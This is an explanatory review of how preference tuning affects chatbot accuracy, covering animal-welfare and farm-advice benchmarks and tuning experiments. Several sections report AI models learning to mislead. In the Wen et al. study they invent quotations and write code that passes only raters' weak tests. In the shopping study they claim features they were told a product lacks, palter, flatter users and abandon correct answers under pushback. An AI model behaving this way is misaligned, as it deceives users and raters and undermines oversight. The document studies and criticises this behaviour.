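An earlier prototype, AnimaLLM, puts questions to a chatbot and scores each answer out of 100 for truthfulness and, separately, for consideration of the animal's own perspective. Ghose, Tse and colleagues built it for *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (2024). They wrote 24 queries, such as whether it is okay to experiment on a given animal, and filled in 17 kinds of animal, from dogs to ants. ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.1 answered each query about each animal from eight viewpoints, including their default one, public opinion and several ethical theories, giving 3,264 answers per chatbot.

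Both chatbots showed the most consideration for companion animals. Dogs and other pets scored above 70, farmed animals between 30 and 50, and invertebrates such as shrimps below 20, according to *Exploring AI Biases In Animal Welfare*, a summary by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates.

The truthfulness score would be the more useful one here if it measured what its name suggests, but AnimaLLM's instructions defined a truthful answer as one that matches how people actually treat the animal. When asked whether it is okay to experiment on dogs, ChatGPT replied that the issue is complex and opinions vary widely. AnimaLLM gave this reply 85 for truthfulness, although it contains no information about what laboratories do to dogs.

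The definition of truthfulness also lowered scores for moral advice that differed from current practice, even though the claim that people ought to treat chickens better is no less true because most people don't. Answers about chickens from a viewpoint that treats animals as resources averaged 82 for truthfulness and 3 for consideration. Answers from a Kantian viewpoint averaged 60 for truthfulness and 97 for consideration.

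ChatGPT 4 did all of the scoring, including for its own answers, and nobody had validated the scores against human judgement. Ghose and colleagues present their results as a trial of the method, not as conclusions. The results are best read as a historical record, and the score of 85 is not evidence that ChatGPT knew how laboratories or farms operate.

Later tests improved on parts of this. The Animal Harm Benchmark has 4,350 questions, 1,850 of them from animal-related communities on Reddit, and uses three models as judges instead of one. Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* reports a similar ranking of species on the benchmark, with more protective answers about elephants and dolphins than about shrimps and sardines. Wording mattered a lot. Asking whether it was "okay" to experiment on an animal drew more harmful answers than asking whether it was "problematic".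 The three judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) were also among the models tested. The benchmark leaves out eggs and milk, so it doesn't cover dairy farms.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used a newer test called ANIMA to study where a model's regard for animals comes from. The test has 26 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marks each answer as a pass or fail on up to 13 ethical dimensions. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked compassion for animals with good outcomes. This model scored 77%, while a version trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. The lead disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals.

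The comparison between documents and question-and-answer pairs was uneven, because the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the answers only 0.19 million. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and marked the test, so it may have given higher marks to text that resembled its own.

The lead's disappearance still matters for anyone trying to trace an error to preference tuning. If unrelated training can reduce regard for animals, a change that appears after tuning may be a side effect rather than something raters preferred. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also tried a stage of preference tuning with AI feedback and report that it made no difference to their results.

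Their documents consistently described compassionate institutions as more efficient and innovative. That may be true in some places, but giving each pig more room often raises a farmer's costs. A model that applied the claim too broadly could score higher on ANIMA while giving more idealised answers about farming, so kindness and accuracy need separate tests.

### Exams and agronomists

Most people have no preconception of how much nitrogen rice needs, so raters are unlikely to favour the same wrong answer. Errors about crops are therefore more likely to come from gaps in the model's knowledge than from raters' preferences. The model may give a wrong dose, recommend a banned pesticide or offer advice meant for another region.

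*AgriEval* (2025) tested 51 models on 14,697 multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese university exams. It also includes 2,167 open questions. Specialists collected and checked the material, which covers crops, forestry, fish, livestock, grassland and herbal medicine. GPT-4 wrote extra wrong options, which specialists reviewed, to give single-answer questions seven choices and make guessing harder. The best model, Qwen-Plus from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 63.21% right, compared with 54.92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50.01% for GPT-4o.

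Two details suggest that the models lacked relevant knowledge. Giving them reference texts improved their results on specialised tasks, which would not have happened if they had already learned the facts but left them out of their answers. Chinese models also did better than American models of similar size. Qwen2-72B scored 62.72% and Llama 3 70B scored 43.16%, probably in part because Qwen's developers had trained it on more Chinese text. Some errors were unrelated to agriculture, because most models tended to choose the options listed first. All these models have since been replaced, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a chatbot would answer a farmer today.

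Farmers ask about their own fields rather than the facts people memorise for exams. For *Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture*, Zaremehrjerdi, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) generated tens of thousands of questions about particular crops, US states, soils and weather, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them. Ten advanced graduate students in agronomy at Iowa State University checked 200 of the answers, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each without help from AI. They marked 57 (28.5%) as wrong.

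Of the wrong answers, 55.1% contained a factual error and 14.8% left out a common recommendation. Another 28.6% stopped before the end, which looks more like the result of a length limit than of missing knowledge. The team also sorted the students' comments into patterns. The most common was general advice on fertiliser or pesticide without a soil test (13.9%). Others were a poor fit with the region or the crop's life cycle (10.3%) and outdated or banned chemicals (7.3%). Usually only one student checked each answer, but the group met regularly to agree on standards.

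To test how well a model could do the same job, the team turned the students' comments into a marking scheme and had GPT-4.1 apply it to all 51,800 answers. It rejected about 13.5% of them, less than half the share that the students had found wrong, and the team estimates that roughly 15% of the answers it kept are still incorrect. GPT-4.1 missed many errors even with specialists' criteria to work from, which makes the tests of regard for animals, where models did the marking, look less reliable.

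Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues made 100 of the better answers, after corrections by the students, into a benchmark called AgReason. A model marks each new answer by comparing its statements with the reference answer. Two numbers go into the result. Precision is the share of the answer's statements that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's facts that the answer includes. The two combine into an F1 score:

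F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer passes if its F1 is at least 0.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the 13 models from outside the team, passed on 36% of questions, and GPT-4o passed on 5%. An answer could fail without giving wrong advice, because sound advice that wasn't in the reference lowered its score. Gemini's average recall was 0.778 and its average precision 0.727, so about three-quarters of what it wrote matched the reference. The team acknowledges that other correct answers may exist.

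### Teaching a chatbot local facts

If the problem is missing facts, supplying them should help. The non-profit Digital Green runs FarmerChat, an advice service for small-scale farmers in India and several African countries. For *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) collected 11,966 questions for use in the northern Indian state of Bihar, with answers that agricultural specialists had corrected. The researchers split the answers into 110,723 short facts, each containing one instruction with its dose, timing or method.

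They then trained GPT-4o Mini to list the relevant facts for a question, using supervised tuning on example answers rather than raters' preferences. A second model turned the list into friendly advice with safety warnings.

On 1,197 questions that the model had not seen, tuning raised recall from 26.2% to 50.3% and lowered precision from 64.3% to 53.3%. The tuned model gave more of the facts that specialists wanted, but also more statements that the specialists' answers did not contain. Singh and colleagues accept this because they think leaving out a safety precaution or a dose is riskier than adding something slightly imprecise. That is reasonable for an extra tip about weeding but not for an invented dose, so they also checked answers to 200 pesticide questions for direct contradictions. These fell from 3.2% to 1.4%, or from about six to three, too few cases to establish much.

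Four agronomists also compared the original and tuned models' answers to 308 questions, without knowing which model wrote which. They had to choose one answer each time, and they preferred the tuned model's for 203 questions (65.9%). Only one agronomist judged each question, so it is unclear how often they would have agreed.

A different reference standard could have reversed the result. On a measure that checks statements against Wikipedia, which contains little about fertiliser schedules in Bihar, the tuned model scored slightly worse than the original, 0.68 against 0.72.

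More training data did not always improve recall. With about 62,000 examples from mixed sources, many of them written by models, recall fell to 23.6%, below where it started. With 130,000 examples it rose to 43.8%, still lower than with the 12,000 examples from specialists.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the improvement may not come entirely from new knowledge. They cite earlier research estimating that models encode about 40% more factual knowledge than appears in their answers. The original GPT-4o Mini gave short, cautious answers, and training may partly have led it to include facts it had already encoded. If so, some vague crop advice would come from a cautious answering style, which preference tuning could well have instilled. Researchers could check by prompting the original model directly for each missing dose.

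Specialists can also take part in preference tuning itself. In *Towards Inclusive, Contextual, and Balanced Agricultural Advisories*, Nganga, Grossi and Wanjau (2025) refined GPT-5's advice for Kenya using more than 2,800 questions that farmers had sent by text message. They combined new prompts, specialist review and RLHF, and report 27% more satisfactory answers. Because the three were combined, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them, but it suggests that feedback from people who know the field need not push a model towards answers that are pleasing but wrong.

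### What farmers report

Field results so far mostly concern use and satisfaction. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five trial services in Kenya and Bihar. A study of 800 farmers found a net promoter score of about 60. This score is the percentage of people who would warmly recommend a service minus the percentage who would not. A score of 60 is high, but farmers can be satisfied with wrong advice, especially before the harvest.

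Digital Green says in *Cultivating the Future* that FarmerChat has over a million users. It also said, at a webinar summarised in Digital Agri Hub's *Unlocking the promise of generative AI in agriculture*, that over 30% of its Kenyan users reported adopting a practice. Both figures come from Digital Green itself, and adopting a practice helps only if the practice suits the farm. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* credits an Indian government chatbot with resolving 8.2 million queries, but these were about subsidy payments, not growing crops.

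Singh and colleagues call for trials that measure yields and crop losses. Until then, the main safeguard is having a person check the advice. PxD, an organisation that sends farmers advice by phone, is piloting AI-customised messages for Indian coffee growers and keeps its agronomists in charge of what it sends.

### One pesticide question

In an invented example, a farmer in Bihar asks a chatbot how to control aphids on mustard, and it replies, "Aphids are a common pest of mustard and can reduce your yield. Check your plants regularly and encourage natural predators such as ladybirds. If the infestation becomes severe, use a suitable insecticide and always follow the label."

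The answer reads well and nothing in it is false, but an agronomist would want a product, a dose, a time to spray and some assurance that the product is legal on that crop in that state. The table compares it with a model answer from Singh and colleagues and with an altered version of that answer with a dose ten times too high.

| What the agronomist checks | Generic answer | Model answer | Altered answer |
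|---|---|---|---|
| Product | "A suitable insecticide" | Dimethoate 30% EC, or neem oil for a mild attack | Same |
| Dose per litre of water | None | 2 ml of dimethoate, or 5 ml of neem oil | 20 ml of dimethoate, or 5 ml of neem oil |
| Timing | When "severe" | Above 50 aphids per plant, in the evening to spare pollinators | Same |
| Local approval | "Follow the label" | Not stated | Not stated |

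Even for the model answer, the agronomist would have to look up whether dimethoate is currently approved for mustard in Bihar, because approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* that chatbots cite the label or an official source for any pesticide advice and never suggest a dose the label does not allow.

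The model answer contains four facts: the dimethoate dose, the aphid threshold, the evening spraying and the neem oil. Vague instructions don't count as matches, so the generic answer has an F1 of 0. The altered answer matches three of the four facts, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 75%. The altered answer, which could damage the crop, therefore scores far higher than the harmless generic one. Averaging scores for several qualities, such as the six that Li and colleagues ask specialists to rate from 1 to 5, could also hide the overdose. It makes more sense to fail the whole answer if it contains a dangerous dose.

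A rater with no farming knowledge could only guess whether 2 ml or 20 ml was right, so lay raters' choices would make the overdose neither more nor less common.

### Where public values come in

A missing fact cannot explain why a model discusses eating a pig but refuses to discuss eating a dog. Few of the patterns described here are factual errors. The double standard, the rationalisations and the milder judgements of meat than of fur are all consistent with models having learned the public's values, but they do not show at which stage of training this happened.

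Training data is enough to explain most crop errors. A model can recommend a banned pesticide because it learned from text that predates the ban, or give advice for the wrong region because people have written more about other places. In IDEMS's *An Interview with Rikin Gandhi from Digital Green*, Gandhi worries about a bias towards industrial agriculture, which is irrelevant to small farmers. ChatGPT's pastoral images showed the opposite bias. The industrial bias could come from training data if manuals for large farms supply most of the advice on spraying.

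Organic farming is the most likely exception, because the public does have an ideal of it. Digital Green's reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on doses, but less often on whether to recommend organic or chemical methods. A lay rater may well prefer the sound of neem oil to dimethoate, even for a field with far more than 50 aphids per plant. Showing both recommendations to lay raters and agronomists would be a simple way to test whether lay raters favour crop advice that fits an ideal, like the green pasture for farm animals.

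## Training experiments that compare what raters approve with what is correct

None of the farming studies compared a model just before preference tuning with the same model just after. Other researchers have made this comparison, mostly with small open models, using questions about long texts, programming problems, shopping advice and general knowledge. Training made wrong answers more common or harder to spot in some of these experiments and made answers more accurate in others. The result seems to depend mainly on whether the people and reward models giving feedback could check the facts.

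These experiments have to measure approval and correctness separately. If approval rises and correctness doesn't, raters may be accepting more wrong answers or recognising more of the right ones. To tell which, researchers need to measure how often raters approve wrong answers.

### Wrong answers that became harder to reject

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested two models. Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to questions about long texts and wrote an argument for its choice, while DeepSeek Coder 7B wrote programs to solve programming problems. Both tasks had a good reference standard. Readers with no time limit had determined the right answers about the texts, and each programming problem came with 34 tests on average.

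The raters were 35 freelancers for the reading task and ten computer science and electronics students for the programs. The freelancers could see the text but had only three minutes, and the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after tuning.

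The team tuned the reading model separately with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of text and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, the team had too little human data to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The correlation between this reward and the students' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between the students themselves.

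| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, raters ended up less accurate than chance. The false-acceptance figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after tuning, so the comparison is between wrong answers to the same questions.

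The raters' comments help to explain the change. Before tuning, the reading model often revealed its errors by arguing for one answer and then for the other, or by citing something irrelevant. After tuning, it argued for one answer throughout and supported it with selective or invented quotations. In an answer about open-access publishing, it invented passages full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

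Wrong programs also became harder to catch. Before tuning, they usually failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of the student's tests. In one pair, the program written after tuning passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before, yet it passed every test the student tried. The tuned model's programs were also harder to read, so students relied more on testing. Students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

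Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a wrong answer. It did little better than guessing, although similar probes had been almost perfect at catching flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

### How a hurried rater resembles a layperson

A freelance rater with three minutes to judge an answer about a long text is in a similar position to a member of the public reading about reactor cooling. Neither can check the answer properly, so both have to go by whether it is consistent, specific and backed by evidence. These are sensible criteria, but they become less reliable once training has rewarded a model for meeting them.

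The freelancers differed from ordinary users in important ways, though. A freelancer with another half hour could have found the answer in the text, whereas a layperson could study an answer about reactors all day and still miss the mistake. The freelancers were also paid to find errors, and most users are not.

The experiment tests whether a model can learn to argue persuasively for a wrong answer. Unlike farming, an unfamiliar text has no popular image, so it doesn't test whether raters prefer idealised answers. If raters do prefer them, the two effects could add up, because a well-argued answer that also matches what a rater already believes would be especially hard to reject.

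### The missing texts

The reading results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut each text to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model in training. GPT-4o compared the cut and full texts and judged that in about 86–88% of cases too little remained to answer the question. The reward model received none of the text and scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers.

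In those conditions, the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and the language model could rarely learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models settled on one option, either A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full text to both the model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step before answering. With these changes, tuning on Chatbot Arena votes raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on having the full text. Even then, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, as it had when they repeated the original set-up.

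This objection is serious but not conclusive, because Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and had no human raters. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue very convincingly when it is wrong. Chandna's team reports that Wen's team defended the missing information as part of the design, because real raters often lack information too, although Wen's paper doesn't mention it.

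A reward model that never sees the text is fairly close to what is normal in a specialised field, though a developer would rightly treat it as a bug. A reward model trained on lay raters' choices may have little information about how farmers keep pigs, and it will then score an answer on how it sounds. The cut texts are less realistic, because chatbots often do have the relevant facts. The reading experiment mostly shows that tuning can teach a model to cover a gap in its knowledge with a better argument.

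The programming results are somewhat more reliable. The experiment's code limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, and it cut off about a third of the problems, but the model saw the rest in full. However, the model trained only on two easy tests, not on human preferences. Its results show that a model can learn to pass the kind of check raters make without getting better at the task.

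### Shopping advice when the model has the facts

Researchers can test whether tuning makes a model give answers it has reason to think are false only if they control what information it has. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Machine Bullshit* with an imaginary online shop. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech made without regard for its truth.

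In each scenario, a customer chooses between three products and can see only their prices, while the assistant also has a list of their features. The customer asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen on a television. The researchers varied whether the assistant's list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or gave no information about it, with 1,200 scenarios of each kind. A language model sorted the assistant's replies into positive, negative and uncertain claims.

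The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Information given to the assistant | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. After tuning, it made positive claims 79.1% of the time when it had no information and 70.9% of the time when its list ruled the feature out.

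In the television example, the model before tuning explained that two of the sets did not specify their panel type. The tuned model replied that the same two could potentially offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. It did not explicitly claim that they were OLED sets, but a customer could easily have concluded that they were.

The last row of the table is the clearest evidence in this part of the literature against a knowledge gap as the explanation for false claims. The assistant had been given the right answer and usually avoided the false claim before tuning, but afterwards it made that claim in about two-thirds of cases. The middle row is more like the reading experiment, because the model lacked the fact and should have admitted that.

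The model was tuned on feedback that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. After tuning, more than 80% of its replies received the top rating, a 48% increase. A customer who can see only the price has little reason to give a low rating to a reassuring answer about a feature.

### Belief, claim and the index

Liang and colleagues wanted a measure of how closely a model's claims follow what it treats as true. They put each statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to the first token of the reply as its internal belief, p. The model's explicit claim, y, was 1 if it presented the statement as true and 0 if it presented it as false. Their Bullshit Index is

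BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((mean p when y = 1) − (mean p when y = 0)) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, q is the share of statements the model claims are true, and r is an ordinary correlation between a number and a yes-or-no variable. An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. These invented cases show what the index picks up.

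| Statements the model claims are true | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |

The last row describes a model that consistently lies. It gets the same low index as an honest model because its claims still depend on its beliefs, so a tester also has to check the sign of r to tell the two apart.

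The index distinguishes errors caused by a knowledge gap from claims made regardless of belief. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to most American pigs living outdoors and states that they do, it is wrong, but its claim matches its belief. A model that made many errors of this kind would have a low index, and better training data could fix the problem. If it assigns a probability of 0.1 and makes the claim anyway, more facts about pigs would not help much. The index does not measure whether the beliefs are accurate, so the tester still needs a reference standard.

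Tuning raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). A related measure, the association between the facts given to the assistant and its claims, fell from 0.575 to 0.269, where 1 is a perfect match. Liang and colleagues conclude that tuning weakened the model's tendency to report the truth more than its ability to identify it.

That is plausible, although "indifferent to truth" may be slightly too strong. In the third row of the invented example, the model still endorses the three most likely statements and rejects only the least likely. It just says yes more often, and its index has risen to 0.35. The tuned shopping assistant behaved partly like this, since it still made positive claims more often when the product had the feature than when it didn't. "Internal belief" is also too strong a term for a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which tuning could itself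 affect.

Many of the replies misled customers without containing a false statement. Liang and colleagues use "paltering" for true statements that give a false impression, such as praising an investment fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop, and its association with bad purchases nearly doubled in strength, from −0.49 to −0.89 on their measure of how well the purchase suited the customer. This evidence on soft wording is useful because it covers what people did after reading an answer. But it is less precise than the table of explicit claims, because human judges agreed only slightly better than chance about which replies paltered.

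The increases were much smaller outside the shop. In 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, the four types of misleading language the team measured rose by about 8% to 10%. Many of these scenarios also gave the assistant something to sell or promote. An ordinary question about how farmers keep pigs doesn't, so expecting a jump from 12% to 68% there would be a mistake.

### Raters with the source in front of them

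Preference tuning can also reduce factual errors. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, a small older model, to answer factual questions from a set of reference passages. Crowdworkers with access to the passages compared pairs of answers and chose between them based on all the errors they could find. They spent about six minutes on each question.

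Tuning on these choices raised the share of sentences without a factual error from 74.9% to 78.1%, according to an automatic checker. A model trained on all the available human-written answers scored 75.6% on the same measure. Crowdworkers who examined answers to 200 test questions also found far fewer factual errors after tuning. However, the tuned model's answers became more repetitive or irrelevant.

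Wu and colleagues got better results by asking crowdworkers to mark each error instead of choosing between whole answers. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and the share of sentences without a factual error reached 81.6%. The accuracy reward model also produced this figure, so it may be slightly too high, but human review also found an improvement. One advantage of marking errors is that the training data records what the rater objected to. The reward model trained on overall preferences correctly predicted which of two answers a rater would choose only 57.2% of the time.

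They also removed the accuracy reward and kept the rewards for relevance and completeness. On a separate set of questions, the share of sentences without a factual error then fell from 73.5% before tuning to 64.0% after. The model had learned to answer directly without using the passages, and it made things up. Tuning the same starting model with feedback from the same workers had improved accuracy when the reward also covered facts.

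This result is encouraging for unfamiliar fields because the crowdworkers were not specialists. A rater who has never seen a pig farm can reject a false claim about one if shown the relevant official statistic. The accuracy reward model also had access to the passages, unlike the reward model in Wen's reading experiment. The method would be harder to use for a question about reactor safety, where a layperson might not understand the passage. It also requires the passages to be accurate.

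It is less clear how often ordinary raters go wrong without such help. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that hired members of the public agreed with "domain experts" about 70% of the time. This figure doesn't directly answer the question, because the experts were well-educated in-house raters with a lot of training in rating, not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

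Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers on general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics, and could call a pair a tie. They gave opposite verdicts in only 4.5% of cases, so in most of their disagreements one group preferred an answer and the other called a tie. We can therefore learn little about misconceptions from the 70% figure. Yan and colleagues also report 64% agreement between the in-house raters and GPT-4, but this can't fairly be compared with the 70% because it came from 85 examples selected with a focus on cases where the two human groups had disagreed.

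### Rewarding correct answers

Laboratories can avoid some of these problems by rewarding correctness directly where they can check it. Wen and colleagues tried this with both of their tasks, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. They then had people judge a random 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. False acceptance increased much less than it had when the reward imitated raters. In the reading task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so the model's arguments were unconvincing and raters often chose "unsure". In the programming task, raters became more confident, and their confidence better matched the programs' quality.

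The improvement in reading is a little surprising if the training texts were cut as severely as Chandna and colleagues found. The model may have learned from the few complete cases, or from clues in the questions' wording. A company that used approval ratings to choose between two versions of the model could have missed the gain in accuracy.

A reward that a computer can check can still be a poor one. A computer could check the two easiest programming tests, but training on them produced programs that were more convincing and no more correct. The same could happen with pesticide advice if the marking scheme leaves out the dose.

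### Flattery and giving way to the user

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The paper also describes earlier research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in an Anthropic dataset were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

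Chandna and colleagues criticise Wen's experiment but accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. They distinguish this from training on the judgements of paid raters, who can be given instructions, time and sources. A user who clicks on a thumbs-up may have none of these. But the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update does not by itself show which part of the training caused the flattery, and praising a user's idea is different from giving a false account of how a field works.

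In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families, including some from before and after each stage of training, to see where sycophancy comes from. They added a sentence favouring one option to multiple-choice questions, such as "I think the answer is B". In other trials, they let the model answer first and then objected.

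Counting how often a model changes its answer can be misleading, because a confident model may move a long way toward a suggested answer without switching to it. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the model's lead, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of its own answer to that of the suggested one. The "push" is their term for how much a suggestion shrinks this lead.

If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, its lead is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the suggestion changes these to 50% and 40%, the lead drops to 0.2, a push of about 1.9, even though the model still favours its original answer. The same push would seem to have little effect on a model that starts at 98% against 1%, a lead of 4.6. Later training tends to make models more confident, so a tuned model can appear more independent than it is.

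Even before the later training, every model deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor who specialised in the topic than when it came from an unreliable source. Trusting experts more is often sensible, and a model could have learned to do it from ordinary text. But when the user wrote only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the early models largely kept their answers, while every later version abandoned correct answers more often. If the user also named an alternative, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers about as readily as weakly held ones.

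Some of the later versions had been trained only on example answers, so preference tuning can't be the whole explanation. Yao and colleagues cite two studies that disagree about the details. Blank and colleagues found that giving way increased mainly during preference tuning, while Genadi and colleagues found that small models abandoned their answers about half the time even before later training. Yao and colleagues think differences in measurement partly explain the conflict.

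Yao and colleagues tested only models that have about 7 or 8 billion parameters and are around two years old, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. If they do, how a user expresses a misconception will matter. Opening with "I think most pigs live outdoors" triggers a weakness that comes from the original training text, and better raters might not remove it. Developers later introduced a second weakness, which appears when a user gets the right answer and then objects to it.

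## Questions on which the public and specialists disagree

Surveys have found many questions on which most people and most specialists give different answers. When someone asks a chatbot one of these questions directly, it mostly gives the specialists' answer. If preference tuning pulled models towards what most people believe, the effect should be easiest to see on these questions.

### How wide the gaps are

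Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015) reports the best-known figures, which come from two American surveys conducted in 2014, one of 2,002 adults and one of 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The table shows some of the results.

| Statement | Public | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified (GM) food is safe to eat | 37% | 88% |
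| Food grown with pesticides is safe to eat | 28% | 68% |
| Human activity is the main cause of climate change | 50% | 87% |
| Humans have evolved over time | 65% | 98% |

Pew Research Center also found a smaller gap on building more nuclear power plants, which 45% of the public and 65% of the scientists favoured. These scientists came from every discipline, so few of the 88% would have been specialists in GM crops. But a recent review in the specialist literature, *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, also describes a scientific consensus that the GM food now on sale is no riskier than conventional food.

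On other questions, many people have no opinion. *Rethinking progress*, a review of the debate over GM crops, cites a survey of 20 countries in which a median of 48% thought GM food unsafe, 13% thought it safe and 37% said they didn't know enough. If the people who didn't know guessed at random, about 68% of everyone would choose "unsafe", very close to the invented 70% in the worked example at the start. With β = 0.5, a model that originally called GM food safe 80% of the time would then call it unsafe slightly more than half the time.

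### What models answer when asked directly

Preference tuning does not seem to have pulled models towards the public's view on these questions. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku to vote yes or no on five topics on which specialists largely agree: cutting carbon emissions, allowing GM food, free trade, adding fluoride to water and requiring vaccination for school. Each topic came in two opposite wordings, and 39 of the 40 votes matched the specialists' view. The exception was Claude Sonnet's vote against allowing GM food "because they are safe to consume"; it also voted against banning it. The paper's text says that every vote matched, so the exception may be a misprint in its table.

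A sample answer in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), labelled as coming from 21 models, also correctly gives the scientific consensus in the famous dispute over GM food, which is that it is safe. But the answer leaves an idealised picture of organic farming uncorrected. It attributes organic food's healthy reputation to an "absence of pesticides" without mentioning that organic farmers use some.

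Models may do well on these topics because the disputes are well known. A careful rater will look up GM food because people argue about it, and a developer may write instructions about it. But a rater who wrongly thinks most pigs live outdoors has no reason to check, since hardly anyone argues about that. If so, good answers on famous controversies are weak evidence of how well models represent fields the public rarely sees.

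### Voting as a person would, or for that person's good

Models can also give different answers depending on whose view they represent. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who votes as constituents would, from a trustee, who uses their own judgement about what is good for constituents. Fulay and colleagues had models play both roles for 100 fictional American voters whose biographies GPT-4o had written.

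As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well off the person would be if a proposal passed and if it failed, from 0 to 100. In one version it gave a short-term and a long-term score, which the researchers combined with a weight w:

total = w × short-term score + (1 − w) × long-term score

In the other version, the model scored six successive five-year periods, and the researchers calculated

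total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Each u is the score for one period, and with an α close to 1, later years count almost as much as early ones. In both versions, the trustee voted yes if passing the proposal gave the higher total.

One of the fictional voters, Maria, was a Republican manager who cared for her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. Acting as a trustee, Claude scored passing the proposal at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and rejecting it at 75 and 50. Maria's vote changes to yes when the long term gets more than half the weight.

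For another Republican, Margaret, GPT-4o predicted a vote against a universal pension but scored the pension higher for her in both the short term and the long term, so no choice of w could have produced a vote against it. Her vote changed because the researchers had asked what would benefit her instead of what she would choose, not because of the time horizon.

The next table averages the published results for the four models. It shows the share of votes that agreed with specialists, first when the model predicted a person's vote and then when it gave most weight to that person's long-term interest.

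| Topic | Wording to which specialists say yes | Wording to which specialists say no |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | 75% → 99.5% | 75% → 95% |
| GM food | 78% → 99% | 86% → 45% |
| Free trade | 87% → 99.5% | 61% → 62% |
| Fluoridation | 96% → 100% | 93% → 89% |
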